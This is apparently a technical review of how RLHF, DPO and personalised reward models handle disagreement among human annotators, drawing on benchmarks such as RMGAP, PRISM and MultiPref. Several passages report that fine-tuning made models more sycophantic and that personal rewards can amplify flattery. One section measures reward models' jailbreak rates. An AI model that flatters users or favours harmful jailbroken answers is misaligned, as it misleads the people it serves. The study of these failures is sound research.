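The reward model in these experiments had no access to the instructions that the groups followed. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) instead tested reward models on prompts that make the preference clear. Its benchmark has 1,097 test items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each item, language models wrote four responses that differed widely in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each response then got its own prompt, written to suit it. In one item, a terse, highly formal definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty one with a request to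 explain the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

A reward model that ignores the prompt and always ranks the four responses the same way would get exactly half the pairs right, because for any two responses, one tailored prompt favours the first and another favours the second. It would pick the best of the four a quarter of the time. The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, got 70.0% of pairs right. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general language model asked to rank the responses, had the highest score for picking the best of the four, at 49.3%. The top models are therefore less than halfway from ignoring the stated preference to following it perfectly.

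The models are also sensitive to how a prompt is worded. Zhou and Li paraphrased each prompt twice and counted how often a model gave the same ranking for all three versions. Skywork-Reward-V2 did so 58% of the time and Qwen3-235B only 16%. This measure needs to be read together with accuracy, since a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

RMGAP measures reward models' failures to use context, which developers can hope to fix with better training. Its results look like support for the impossibility argument but don't test it, because the preference is in the prompt and one reward function could therefore score 100%. The benchmark is also synthetic: language models wrote both the responses and the tailored prompts, which the paper lists as a limitation, though Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the items by hand.

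### How often real annotators disagree

Language models reproduce human disagreement poorly. In Kirk, Liu and colleagues' *PRISM-X* (2026), GPT-4o simulated each participant in an experiment with real people. It ranked the tested models in roughly the same order as the participants did, but it predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow, and the simulated users were much more alike than the real ones. Language models used as judges also tend to pick a winner even when people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a judge did so in 73.8% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset that divided annotators, and in 73.1% of those on which they agreed.

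Measuring real disagreement requires data that record who gave each label, and the main public datasets of this kind suit different questions.

| Dataset | Size | Annotators per item | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people in 75 countries, 27,172 comparisons | One | Following one person across prompts |
| MultiPref | About 10,000 pairs | Four | Disagreement about the same pair |
| HelpSteer2 | About 12,000 pairs | Three to five | Disagreement about the same pair |
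| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries, 233,319 comparisons | At least ten on 2,582 prompts | Both |
| DICES | Conversations rated for safety | Several | Disagreement about safety |

The PRISM dataset is the usual choice for research on personal preferences, but it can't be used to measure how often two people disagree about the same answers, because its participants wrote their own prompts. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tests a method that needs several users to judge the same prompts, so it replaces PRISM's annotators with language models playing users.

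Zhang, Wang and colleagues report disagreement rates of 39% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2. They also report a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was quite low for both datasets, at 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Strong disagreement, in which some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, was rarer, occurring in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

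A high rate of disagreement doesn't by itself show that people want different things. Suppose four annotators all prefer A, but each picks it only 88% of the time because of lapses and hesitation. The chance that all four give the same answer is 0.88⁴, or about 60%, so they would split on 40% of pairs, about the rate in MultiPref. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found differing tastes in the divided pairs, which counts against this explanation.

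### Divided pairs look like any other pair to a reward model

In theory, a pooled reward model should at least reflect disagreement by giving two responses nearly equal rewards when people are evenly split between them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by training reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluating them on 500 held-out pairs per dataset.

A small gap between two responses' rewards mostly fails to predict that annotators will disagree about them. Researchers scored these predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote made little difference, with scores of 0.44 and 0.49. Two large public reward models did no better on MultiPref.

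The theory assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit each pair separately. A real reward model is trained on a few labels per pair and must generalise from the text to new pairs. It can learn that annotators tend to like longer answers without learning which questions make them disagree about length. To shrink the gap on divided pairs, it would have to learn where annotators disagree, and standard training seems to teach it little about this.

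Reward models can partly learn where annotators disagree, though. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained other models to predict both an average reward and a spread for each response, and these detected disagreement with scores of 0.62 on MultiPref and up to 0.65 on HelpSteer2. But they were no better than ordinary models at predicting which response an annotator would choose. On MultiPref, the best of them was right 66.4% of the time, and the best ordinary model 66.3%.

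### How much of the disagreement belongs to the person?

The impossibility argument needs differences that last, since no group reward can capture a choice that a person would make differently next week.

Repeated questions can separate lasting differences from inconsistency. For a given pair, let p be a person's chance of choosing A, which may vary from one person to the next. Then

(agreement of a person with themselves) − (agreement between two people) = 2 · Var(p)

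where the first term is the chance that one person gives the same answer twice and the second is the chance that two random people give the same answer. If the two rates are equal, everyone has the same p and the disagreement is noise. The wider the gap between them, the more people really differ.

To compare how often people agree with each other and with their own earlier judgments, both rates have to come from the same pairs of responses, and the published figures generally don't. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged answers that drew on an assistant's memory of the user, and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response the second time in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 59% of cases where they had called it "slightly better". InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The tasks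 are very different and the retest is tiny, so subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless. But the figures do show that it is risky to treat every disagreement between people as a difference in preferences, because people may disagree with their own earlier judgments nearly as often.

Other evidence suggests that people are inconsistent to varying degrees. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, and found that most annotators' ratings varied less within a theme than they would at random. Annotators' consistency formed a continuous range, with no cluster of careless people whom a developer could remove. For spoken answers, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) estimates that developers need three or four raters per item to get even moderately reliable ratings.

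People differ reliably in how they use a rating scale. PRISM's participants rated responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the interface recorded as a number out of 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained one reward model on pooled PRISM preferences, then fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 people to convert the model's reward into that person's ratings. To avoid overfitting, he pulled each line towards the population average, more strongly for people with fewer ratings. The typical error on ratings not used in the fitting fell by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3.

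That improvement is weak evidence about what people prefer. A line with a positive slope never changes which of two responses scores higher, so accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%. Raj also found that most of the gain remained when he scrambled the rewards, so that part came from people's personal baselines. Differences in baseline look like disagreement in raw ratings but not in comparisons.

### Do demographic groups predict preferences?

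Chakraborty and colleagues cite DICES for the claim that groups defined by race, ethnicity, age or gender have highly varied preferences. DICES contains safety judgements, and people's backgrounds may well matter more in those than in a choice between a long and a short explanation of a recipe, so the claim needs separate evidence for ordinary chatbot answers.

The available evidence suggests demographic categories are a poor guide to individuals. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained the differences between people's fitted lines. After correcting for the number of tests, only the link between gender and a person's baseline remained, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation. This result concerns how people use the rating scale, so it doesn't rule out stronger demographic differences in what they choose.

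For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed about 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests and picked one of four answers to each. Three of the answers were written to differ in values, for example by appealing to tradition, appealing to reason and social change, or balancing the two. The researchers then averaged each person's choices to get a score on each of two scales that political scientists use to compare cultures.

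Every country had substantial numbers of people in all four quadrants formed by the two scales, so treating a country as one group would hide much of the variation. The scores had a single peak near the balanced answers and thinned out on all sides, rather than forming separate camps. The strength of the theorem's bound depends on how the population is divided into groups, and a population with a single peak has no natural boundaries between groups.

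### Pooled and personal models tested on real people

If pooling preferences makes a model much worse for individuals, a model fitted to each person should do clearly better with that person. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the original PRISM data in two ways. They trained one model with DPO on everyone's preferences together. They trained the other with a variant of DPO that also learns a set of numbers to represent each user and adds them to the prompt.

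Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries came back. Each talked with both models, as well as the original Llama model and a Llama model whose prompt included a written description of the user. They then rated and ranked the four without knowing which was which.

People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two. The researchers called the margin between the personal model and the pooled one "surprisingly small". The written descriptions also helped little, whether they contained only demographic facts or a summary of the person's stated and revealed preferences.

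In this case, most of the benefit came from tastes that people share. Some of those tastes are worrying, since fine-tuning also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues point out that people reward these traits in short tests, though the traits may harm them in the long run. A pooled model can also adapt to individuals indirectly, because people with different preferences tend to ask different questions and the model can learn which kind of answer goes with each.

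The small margin is an estimate of what one method could learn from limited data. Half of PRISM's annotators gave 19 comparisons or fewer, all on answers that models had been told to keep under 50 words, and participants' tastes may have changed in two years. A personal model trained on thousands of a person's choices might do much better. An average over 530 people could also hide a few who lose a lot from pooling, and the alignment gap in the theorem is a loss to a particular group. Raj's results give some reason to suspect this. His adjusted rewards improved the average Bradley-Terry loss, which measures how well rewards predict choices, by 5.7%, but the median barely changed because a minority of unusual users accounted for the gain.

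Tests of reward models alone tend to find that they predict individual preferences poorly, but don't show that pooling is the cause. Raj's pooled model correctly predicted 64.0% of choices by 278 PRISM participants who were not in its training data. Personal rewards could do much better, but nobody knows how much of the remaining 36% is noise. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested general reward models on user-specific preferences. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 scored 66% to 75% depending on the topic, while the 20-billion-parameter version scored only 63% to 67%. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), the scores from reward models trained on human ratings of personalised answers correlated with such ratings at only about 0.3. The trained annotators in that study agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how well any single model could have done.

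Better reward accuracy may not translate into better answers either. Raj cites a study by Rezk and colleagues, on another benchmark of personal preferences, that found a rank correlation of 0.08 to 0.31 between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's accuracy. These low correlations also weaken Chakraborty and colleagues' inference that, because the reward model was 42% accurate for the minority, the trained language model will serve the minority badly.

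### Disagreements that the data never captured

The limited range of responses may explain part of the small benefit from personalisation. People can only reveal a preference between the answers they see, and developers usually sample those answers from similar language models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues put their survey's requests to 21 models and classified the replies. Nearly all the English replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that matched only 41% of people's scores. When they sampled four replies to a request, an average of only 15% of sets across models included an answer reflecting traditional values, so people who wanted one usually couldn't have chosen it.

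They then tested how much this matters for training. They took the prompts from PRISM, had GPT-4o label the responses according to one set of values at a time, and trained Llama models on the labels. With PRISM's original responses, the trained models beat the untrained ones only slightly more often than chance, even though every label came from the same consistent judge. The researchers then asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single reply. The share of response sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and models fine-tuned on these sets had win rates of around 70% to 90%.

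The training data here contained no disagreement, so pooling can't have held the first models back. A separate reward model for each group would also have failed, because the comparisons contained hardly any information about the values in question. The personal model in PRISM-X learned from PRISM's original responses and had the same limitation. Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected with the more varied responses, has a median of 67 comparisons per person and would allow a stronger test.

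## Which methods keep the disagreement, and what do they cost?

Each remedy for single-reward RLHF drops a premise of the impossibility theorem, but it needs better data or more models. The developer also has to make choices that are settled by default when preferences are pooled.

| Approach | Premise it drops | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per group, one policy | One reward stands for everyone | Several comparisons per person, linked by an identifier |
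| A reward that depends on the user | The reward model knows nothing about the annotator, and everyone gets one policy | Several comparisons from every user, new ones included |
| A spread of scores for each response | Each response has one score | Anonymous comparisons |
| A set of rewards, each with its own policy | One reward and one policy | Several people's answers on each pair, without identifiers |
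| Context written into the prompt | The reward model sees only the request and the response | Comparisons made under a stated context |

### One reward per group

MaxMin-RLHF begins by sorting the annotators into groups. The developer chooses the number of groups, gives each one a reward model, and then uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps until the groups stop changing. The first step assigns each person to the group whose reward model makes their choices most probable. The second step retrains each model on the comparisons made by the people in its group.

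Suppose someone compares ten pairs like the one in the two-group example and chooses the A-type answer seven times. Those choices are about 3,000 times more probable under group 1's reward than under group 2's, so it is easy to assign that person to group 1. With only one comparison per person, the procedure can only group people by that answer. Everyone who chose A lands in the same group, which then looks unanimous, so its fitted reward gap grows without limit.

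To train the policy, Chakraborty and colleagues then repeatedly estimate each group's average reward under the current policy and take one step of ordinary RLHF using the reward of the group with the lowest average. Suppose group 1's rewards are +1 for A and −1 for B, and group 2's are the reverse. If the model currently answers A 73% of the time, group 1 averages 0.46 and group 2 averages −0.46, so the step uses group 2's reward and makes A less common. Once A falls below 50%, group 1 has the lower average and the next step makes A more common. The policy ends up answering A near 50% of the time. Training uses each group's reward in about half the steps, which amounts to training on a single reward that weights the two groups equally.

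Comparisons leave constants in each group's rewards undetermined, and the resulting policy depends on those constants. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, each group makes the same choices under all of the following rewards.

| Group 1's rewards for A and B | Group 2's rewards for A and B | Share of A answers under MaxMin |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 50% |
| 2, 0 | −2, 0 | 12% |
| 0, −2 | 0, 2 | 88% |

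In the second row, group 2's average reward can't rise above zero and group 1's can't fall below it. Group 2 therefore always counts as the worst-off group, and the model becomes group 2's ideal model. The second and third rows differ only in which answer has a reward of zero. In practice nobody makes that choice. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change the logistic loss, so each reward model keeps whatever offset its starting weights and training gave it.

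The obvious repair is to subtract each group's average reward under the reference policy. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, centres rewards this way for a different purpose and notes that it changes neither a user's predicted choices nor the best policy for that user. But centring does change MaxMin's result, and it isn't neutral, because it measures each group's gain over the reference model and so makes that model the standard of fairness. If the reference model answers A 90% of the time, MaxMin on centred rewards leaves it at 90%, because any change helps one group exactly as much as it hurts the other. Minimising the largest alignment gap, which needs no constants, would give 85% at β = 1.

 

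### When the worst-off group is tiny or hostile

The MaxMin objective does not depend on group size. If group 2 shrank from a fifth of the population to a thousandth, the policy in the first row of the table would still answer A half the time, and 99.9% of people would bear the loss.

A hostile group can do more damage. Suppose a few annotators reward exactly what everyone else dislikes. With centred rewards, any improvement for the others is an equal loss for this group, so the policy with the best worst case is the untrained reference model, and a few annotators have blocked all training. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a related warning that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

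One reply is that an egalitarian rule is meant to protect small groups, since averaging already favors large ones. Another is that a tiny group will rarely get its own reward model, because when the number of groups is fixed in advance, splitting a large group usually improves the fit more than separating out a handful of people. But this also leaves tiny groups that deserve protection without it. A developer could also exclude groups that want harmful answers, enforce safety limits separately, or use a rule somewhere between the minimum and the average. These options are all workable, but each requires someone to decide which groups count before the algorithm runs.

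### A reward for each user

Personalised methods avoid the compromise by letting the reward depend on who is asking. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each user by a short vector of numbers, z, which nobody observes directly. An encoder network reads several of the user's past comparisons and produces a probability distribution q over z. The reward model then takes z as an extra input, and training maximises

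E[log σ(r(winner, z) − r(loser, z))] − KL(q(z | past comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term favors a z that explains the user's choices. The second pulls q towards a common prior p(z), so a user with little data gets a reward close to a typical one. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes an implementation in which a frozen language model turns the past comparisons into vectors, and a small two-layer network computes the reward from z and each new response. The policy can also take z as an input, so a single network can behave differently for different users.

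Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a simpler structure borrowed from recommender systems. A shared model gives every response several basic rewards R₁ to R_B, and user i's reward is a weighted average of them:

r_i(x, y) = Σ w_ik · R_k(x, y)

Training fits the basic rewards and each user's weights together. Unlike ordinary pooling, it averages the loss within each user first, so a person who supplied 500 comparisons counts no more than one who supplied 20. Adding a new user requires fitting only that user's weights, with the basic rewards held fixed.

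If the two basic rewards are those of groups 1 and 2, with gaps of +2 and −2, a new user who chooses A in seven of ten similar comparisons gets a weight of 0.71 on the first and a personal gap of 0.85. But ten comparisons are weak evidence, because a person with no preference would have about a one-in-three chance of choosing one of the two answers at least seven times. At β = 0.1, a policy trained on a gap of 0.85 would then give that person the same answer more than 99.9% of the time.

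Evidence that personal rewards help is mixed. Poddar and colleagues report improvements of 10–25% over earlier methods in predicting rewards on language tasks where users' preferences conflict. Kang contrasts favourable results like these with a study by Rezk and colleagues, in which models without personalisation often did as well or better. In PRISM-X, real users liked a personal model only slightly more than a pooled one.

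Better methods could use information that current ones miss. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the best frontier model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain, while an oracle was nearly perfect, so label noise can't explain most of the errors. It is harder to measure progress in the responses that models generate. Bose and colleagues point out that the people in an old dataset aren't available to judge new ones, and that researchers often substitute automatic judges that are built on a single pooled reward and favour the majority's tastes.

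### How diverse do the users have to be?

Personal rewards are learned partly from other users' data, so they work only if those users reveal enough about what people can care about. Kang tries to state exactly how much is enough. In his model, a shared function φ turns each response into J features, and user i's reward is ⟨λ_i, φ(x, y)⟩, where λ_i is that user's vector of weights. Users choose according to a many-option version of the Bradley-Terry model. Kang measures success by regret, the reward a user loses when the system recommends its top-ranked response instead of the user's real favourite.

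The danger is a wrong feature function φ′ that fits the users' choices almost as well as the true one but recommends the wrong responses. How visible the mistake is to the users is

E[⟨λ_i, φ′(x, y) − φ(x, y)⟩²]

averaged over users, prompts and the reference model's responses. Kang's diversity condition requires this quantity to stay above some fixed positive number for every φ′ that causes wrong recommendations while leaving the users' weights almost unchanged. It is enough for the weight vectors to span all J directions, because then no change in the features is invisible to everybody.

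Kang also assumes that the possible models form a compact set and vary continuously, and that every user's favourite response beats the runner-up by at least some fixed margin. He proves that if the diversity condition holds, the total regret of a system that keeps refitting its rewards and acting on them never exceeds a fixed ceiling, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. He concludes that user diversity is both necessary and sufficient for bounded regret.

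The necessity half appears to be trivial, because the background assumptions already imply the condition. If the condition failed, there would be a sequence of wrong models whose errors became harder and harder to detect but still caused wrong recommendations. By compactness, the sequence would approach a limit that gives every user exactly the true rewards. Models close enough to that limit would have reward errors smaller than half the margin between a user's favourite response and the runner-up. Errors that small can't change which response comes first, so these models would recommend the right responses, which is a contradiction. Kang's own result for a fixed dataset fits this reading, since it has a fast learning rate with no mention of diversity.

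This result depends heavily on the margin assumption, which is a strong one for language because a favourite answer usually has a paraphrase that is almost as good. Kang defends the assumption as a convention that treats imperceptible differences as ties.

The theorems don't cover people who weren't in the training data, and diversity matters more clearly for them. Suppose responses differ in detail and in warmth, and the training users care only about detail, half of them wanting more and half less. The system can't learn anything about warmth from their comparisons. This doesn't hurt the training users, but a new user who wants a warm answer can't get one by reweighting the features the system has learned. The training users disagree as sharply as possible, yet their preferences span only one direction. Two users who both like detail, one slightly preferring warmth and the other slightly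 preferring coolness, would agree far more often, but the system could learn about both detail and warmth from their comparisons.

Kang's simulation supports the positive half of the theory. With ten users and ten features, regret had flattened within 200,000 rounds. That is about 20,000 comparisons per user, whereas the median participant in the Community Alignment dataset supplied 67.

### Flattery and other risks of personal rewards

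*One Adapts to Any* (2026) lists several ways a personal reward can go wrong. It may overfit a person's earlier judgements and amplify extreme preferences. A policy can also exploit the reward's errors more easily because the reward is based on so little feedback. Personal rewards also require the developer to store information about what each user likes.

Personal rewards raise a particular concern about flattery, because pooling limits one kind of it. Suppose half of users prefer answers that agree with one side of a political dispute, with a reward gap of 2, and the other half prefer the opposite side by the same amount. Pooled comparisons give the two answers equal rewards, so training doesn't favour either side. Personal rewards keep both gaps, and at β = 0.1 each user would almost always hear their own side. Pooling doesn't limit flattery that everyone enjoys, such as praise for a mediocre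 poem, and in PRISM-X both kinds of fine-tuning made the model more sycophantic.

*One Adapts to Any* suggests combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe outputs. This could stop a model from helping someone who consistently rewards dangerous instructions. It would be less effective against flattery, because an answer that tells people what they want to hear may contain nothing a safety filter would flag.

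### A spread of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, keeps one reward model and one policy but replaces each response's score with a distribution. In the simpler version, the model gives a response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version gives each response a probability for each of several fixed score levels. Both learn from anonymous comparisons by making the observed choices as probable as possible.

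Comparisons between a single pair of responses can't determine the spread of their scores. In the two-group example, a mean gap of 0.61 with a combined standard deviation of 1 predicts that A wins 72.8% of the time, and so does a gap of 6.1 with a standard deviation of 10. The model has to estimate the spread from how a response fares against many others. The model also draws the two scores independently, so it can't represent that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. As Poddar and colleagues note, the method can show that opinion on a response varies, but can't predict what a given user will think.

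Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on a dataset of conversations in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. Nothing in the combined data showed which standard applied. The researchers then used the reward model to score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts on which the harmful response scored higher than the safe one.

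| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

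The cautious versions score a response by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of its mean. A harmful but useful answer scores high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, so its bottom 1% is low. Learning a distribution without this cautious scoring slightly raised the jailbreak rate, so the improvement came entirely from the scoring. The tests covered only reward models, so they don't show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave.

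The method also detected the conflict without prior information about it. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning that a dataset mixes incompatible standards.

Judging a response by the bottom 1% of opinion suits questions of safety better than questions of taste. In the two-group example, 20% of people dislike A and 80% dislike B, so both score equally badly, even though four times as many people dislike B. A bland third answer that nobody minded would beat them both. This method is close to applying the MaxMin rule to each response separately, and it gives a small group of critics as much power as that rule does.

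### A set of rewards that matches the split

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a weighted set of rewards and trains a separate policy on each. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the rewards that rank A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. In the two-group example, a reward that favours A, weighted 0.728, and one that favours B, weighted 0.272, form a calibrated set. Three equally weighted rewards can also reproduce the Condorcet cycle that no single score can represent.

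A small set of rewards can roughly match how annotators split between two responses. If we draw k annotators at random and give each one's reward a weight of 1/k, the expected squared error on a pair that splits p to 1 − p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 rewards, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of no more than ten percentage points. But nobody observes the annotators' full rewards, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set from the percentages alone is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt.

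A greedy procedure builds the set of reward models one at a time. The first model learns to predict the share of annotators who chose each response. Each later model trains on the errors that remain, and the procedure then readjusts the weights of all the models. Each pair of responses needs judgments from several annotators, but the data don't have to identify them.

On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models built from Llama-3-8B matched the preference splits on new prompts better than any reward that always predicts the majority preference could. The improvement levelled off at around six models. Comparing against an always-majority reward is fair for judging a policy trained with a weak KL penalty, because such a policy nearly always gives the top-scoring answer. The comparison is less fair for judging the reward model itself, because a Bradley-Terry model can predict a 72.8%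 split exactly, while an always-majority reward is off by 27 points.

The members of a calibrated set needn't correspond to actual groups of people. Different sets can match the same pairwise splits, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't show which set is right.

They also worry that a set could include a reward that most people would find abhorrent, and prove that removing outliers worsens calibration by only a limited amount. A reward counts as an outlier if its rate of disagreement with a random annotator is more than twice that of the best available reward, plus a further allowance. This offers little protection when people are divided. In MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so even the best reward disagrees with annotators 37% of the time, and an outlier would have to disagree more than 74% of the time. A reward that opposed the majority on every pair would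 disagree only 63% of the time, so it would not be removed. A reward that behaved normally except on the rare prompts that ask for something dangerous would also remain in the set.

Once the policies are trained, the developer can show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. Random choice preserves variety but often gives people the answer someone else wanted. Each extra reward adds another round of fine-tuning and another policy to store and run.

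### Putting the context in the prompt

Pitis and colleagues divide the problem into two steps, first identifying the context and then judging the responses in that context. They show that the error in a predicted reward gap is at most the sum of two parts:

|error| ≤ |true gap − predicted gap in the true context| + |predicted gap in the true context − predicted gap in the guessed context|

For a user from group 2, whose true gap is −2, a good model that knows the context might predict −1.6, an error of 0.4. If the model wrongly guesses that the user belongs to group 1 and predicts +1.8, that guess adds another 3.4 to the error, far more than the model's imperfect judgement does.

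To test the second step alone, they had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which one context makes the first response better and another makes the second better. For instance, a nutrition student or a business student might ask for an essay on pineapple pizza. Without the context, models were right about half the time, as expected. When the context was a one-sentence criterion, GPT-4 Turbo reached 90% accuracy, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model they trained on similar examples reached 98.5%. When the context was a description of the user's situation, GPT-4 Turbo reached 75% and the trained model 96%. On examples from another source, the trained model's accuracy was 79%.

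The same models often scored the ordinarily preferred answer higher even when the context asked for deliberately bad answers. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, did so on 72% of Chatbot Arena pairs, and the trained model did so on 52%. UltraRM dates from 2023 and the trained model from 2024, but the RMGAP results suggest that reward models in 2026 still often fail to account for preferences that the prompt makes clear.

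Users rarely spell out what they want, so Pitis and colleagues also tried inferring a written profile from past choices. They invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo make choices for each. The trained model agreed with those choices 53% of the time without a profile, 64% with one inferred from two comparisons, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the original profile. Real users' choices are probably less consistent than these simulated choices. In PRISM-X, written descriptions of real users helped little.

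A written profile has an advantage over a hidden vector because the user can read and correct it. But a system that infers missing context from someone's name or dialect may rely on stereotypes, and following accurate context can still do harm if the user wants something harmful.

### Whose preferences still count

Even with perfect personalisation, the developer still decides whose preferences shape the parts of the system that everyone shares. The annotators determine which features a personal reward can express, which groups the clustering can find and which contexts the model has learned to recognise. People who never supplied comparisons can only choose among the options the annotators made available.

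The developer also has to decide which disagreements to keep. Halpern and colleagues suggest that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a set of answers that mirrors the population's views. But calling a question contested or an answer neutral is itself a judgement about which groups' disagreement counts.

Some of the people an answer affects never give feedback. If a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving, a personal reward measures how well the letter pleases the landlord. The tenant supplied no comparisons, belongs to none of the groups, and appears in the context only as the landlord describes them.

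## Does the argument apply to training methods other than classic RLHF?

The impossibility proof covers only the procedure in which developers fit a reward model to pooled human comparisons and then train a policy on it. Developers in 2025 and 2026 also use methods that skip the reward model, have another model compare answers, or reward answers that pass an automatic check. Under any of these methods, a group is worse off if its best policy differs from the shared one. The methods differ in who settles the disagreement and at what stage.

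### Direct preference optimisation

DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, minimises this loss for each one:

−log σ(β · log[π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β · log[π(loser) / π_ref(loser)])

DPO's loss is the reward model's logistic loss, with the policy's induced reward, β · log(π / π_ref), in place of r. If the policy can be any distribution, every reward function is the induced reward of some policy, apart from a constant for each prompt that cancels when the loss subtracts one response's reward from the other's. Fitting the policy is then equivalent to fitting the reward, and with unlimited data DPO reaches exactly the same policy as RLHF. The impossibility argument still applies without a separate reward model, because the loss is what pools different people's preferences.

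The Borda theorem also applies to DPO. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO orders the ratios π / π_ref by Borda score, so the result depends on the comparison set, as it does for a pooled reward. In one of their examples, half of users value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value. But if the third response's share of the comparison set rises from 2% to 4%, with the rest split evenly between the other two, the response that DPO ranks highest changes from the second to the first.

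A response can have a high ratio even if the model rarely gives it. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how often training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other one's, compared with the reference model. Suppose the reference model in the two-group example answered A only 10% of the time. DPO at β = 1 would raise that to 23%. Their measure would count this as a correct decision, even though the model still mostly answers B.

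DPO and RLHF diverge because a real language model can't produce every distribution. Under this limit, DPO picks, from the rewards its policies can induce, the one whose predicted choices come closest to the observed ones, with more weight on pairs that have more comparisons. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves this and shows how badly DPO can do even when the whole population shares one reward function. In its example, the rewards are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can't raise A's probability relative to C's without lowering B's.

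Suppose 90% of the comparisons are between A and C, with 5% for each of the other two pairs, and the policy starts out uniform. At β = 1, DPO raises the probability of A from 33% to 54% to fit A's wins over C, and the probability of B, the best response, falls to 16%. The average reward drops from 1.00 before training to 0.87 after it. RLHF with an accurate reward model and the same one-parameter policy would choose B about two-thirds of the time. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables to the DPO loss to bring its solution closer to RLHF's.

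RLHF doesn't always outperform DPO. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the policy is too limited, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF if only the reward model is too limited. If both are too limited, either method can do better. It is plausible that only the reward model would be too limited, since OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

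These comparisons of DPO and RLHF assume that all annotators share one true reward. Disagreement adds an error that a bigger model can't remove. Wills and colleagues' bound on DPO's excess loss has two parts. One comes from limited capacity, and a bigger model can shrink it to almost nothing. The other remains however large the model is, and comes from preference log-odds that don't sum to zero around a loop of three responses, which is typical of mixed groups. The loss in accuracy may still be small. They use a standard inequality to show that it is at most √(2 × excess loss), with the excess loss in nats. Xing found a misfit of 0.0013 bits per vote in Chatbot Arena data, and an excess loss of that size would lower accuracy by at most about four percentage points.

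### AI feedback under a written constitution

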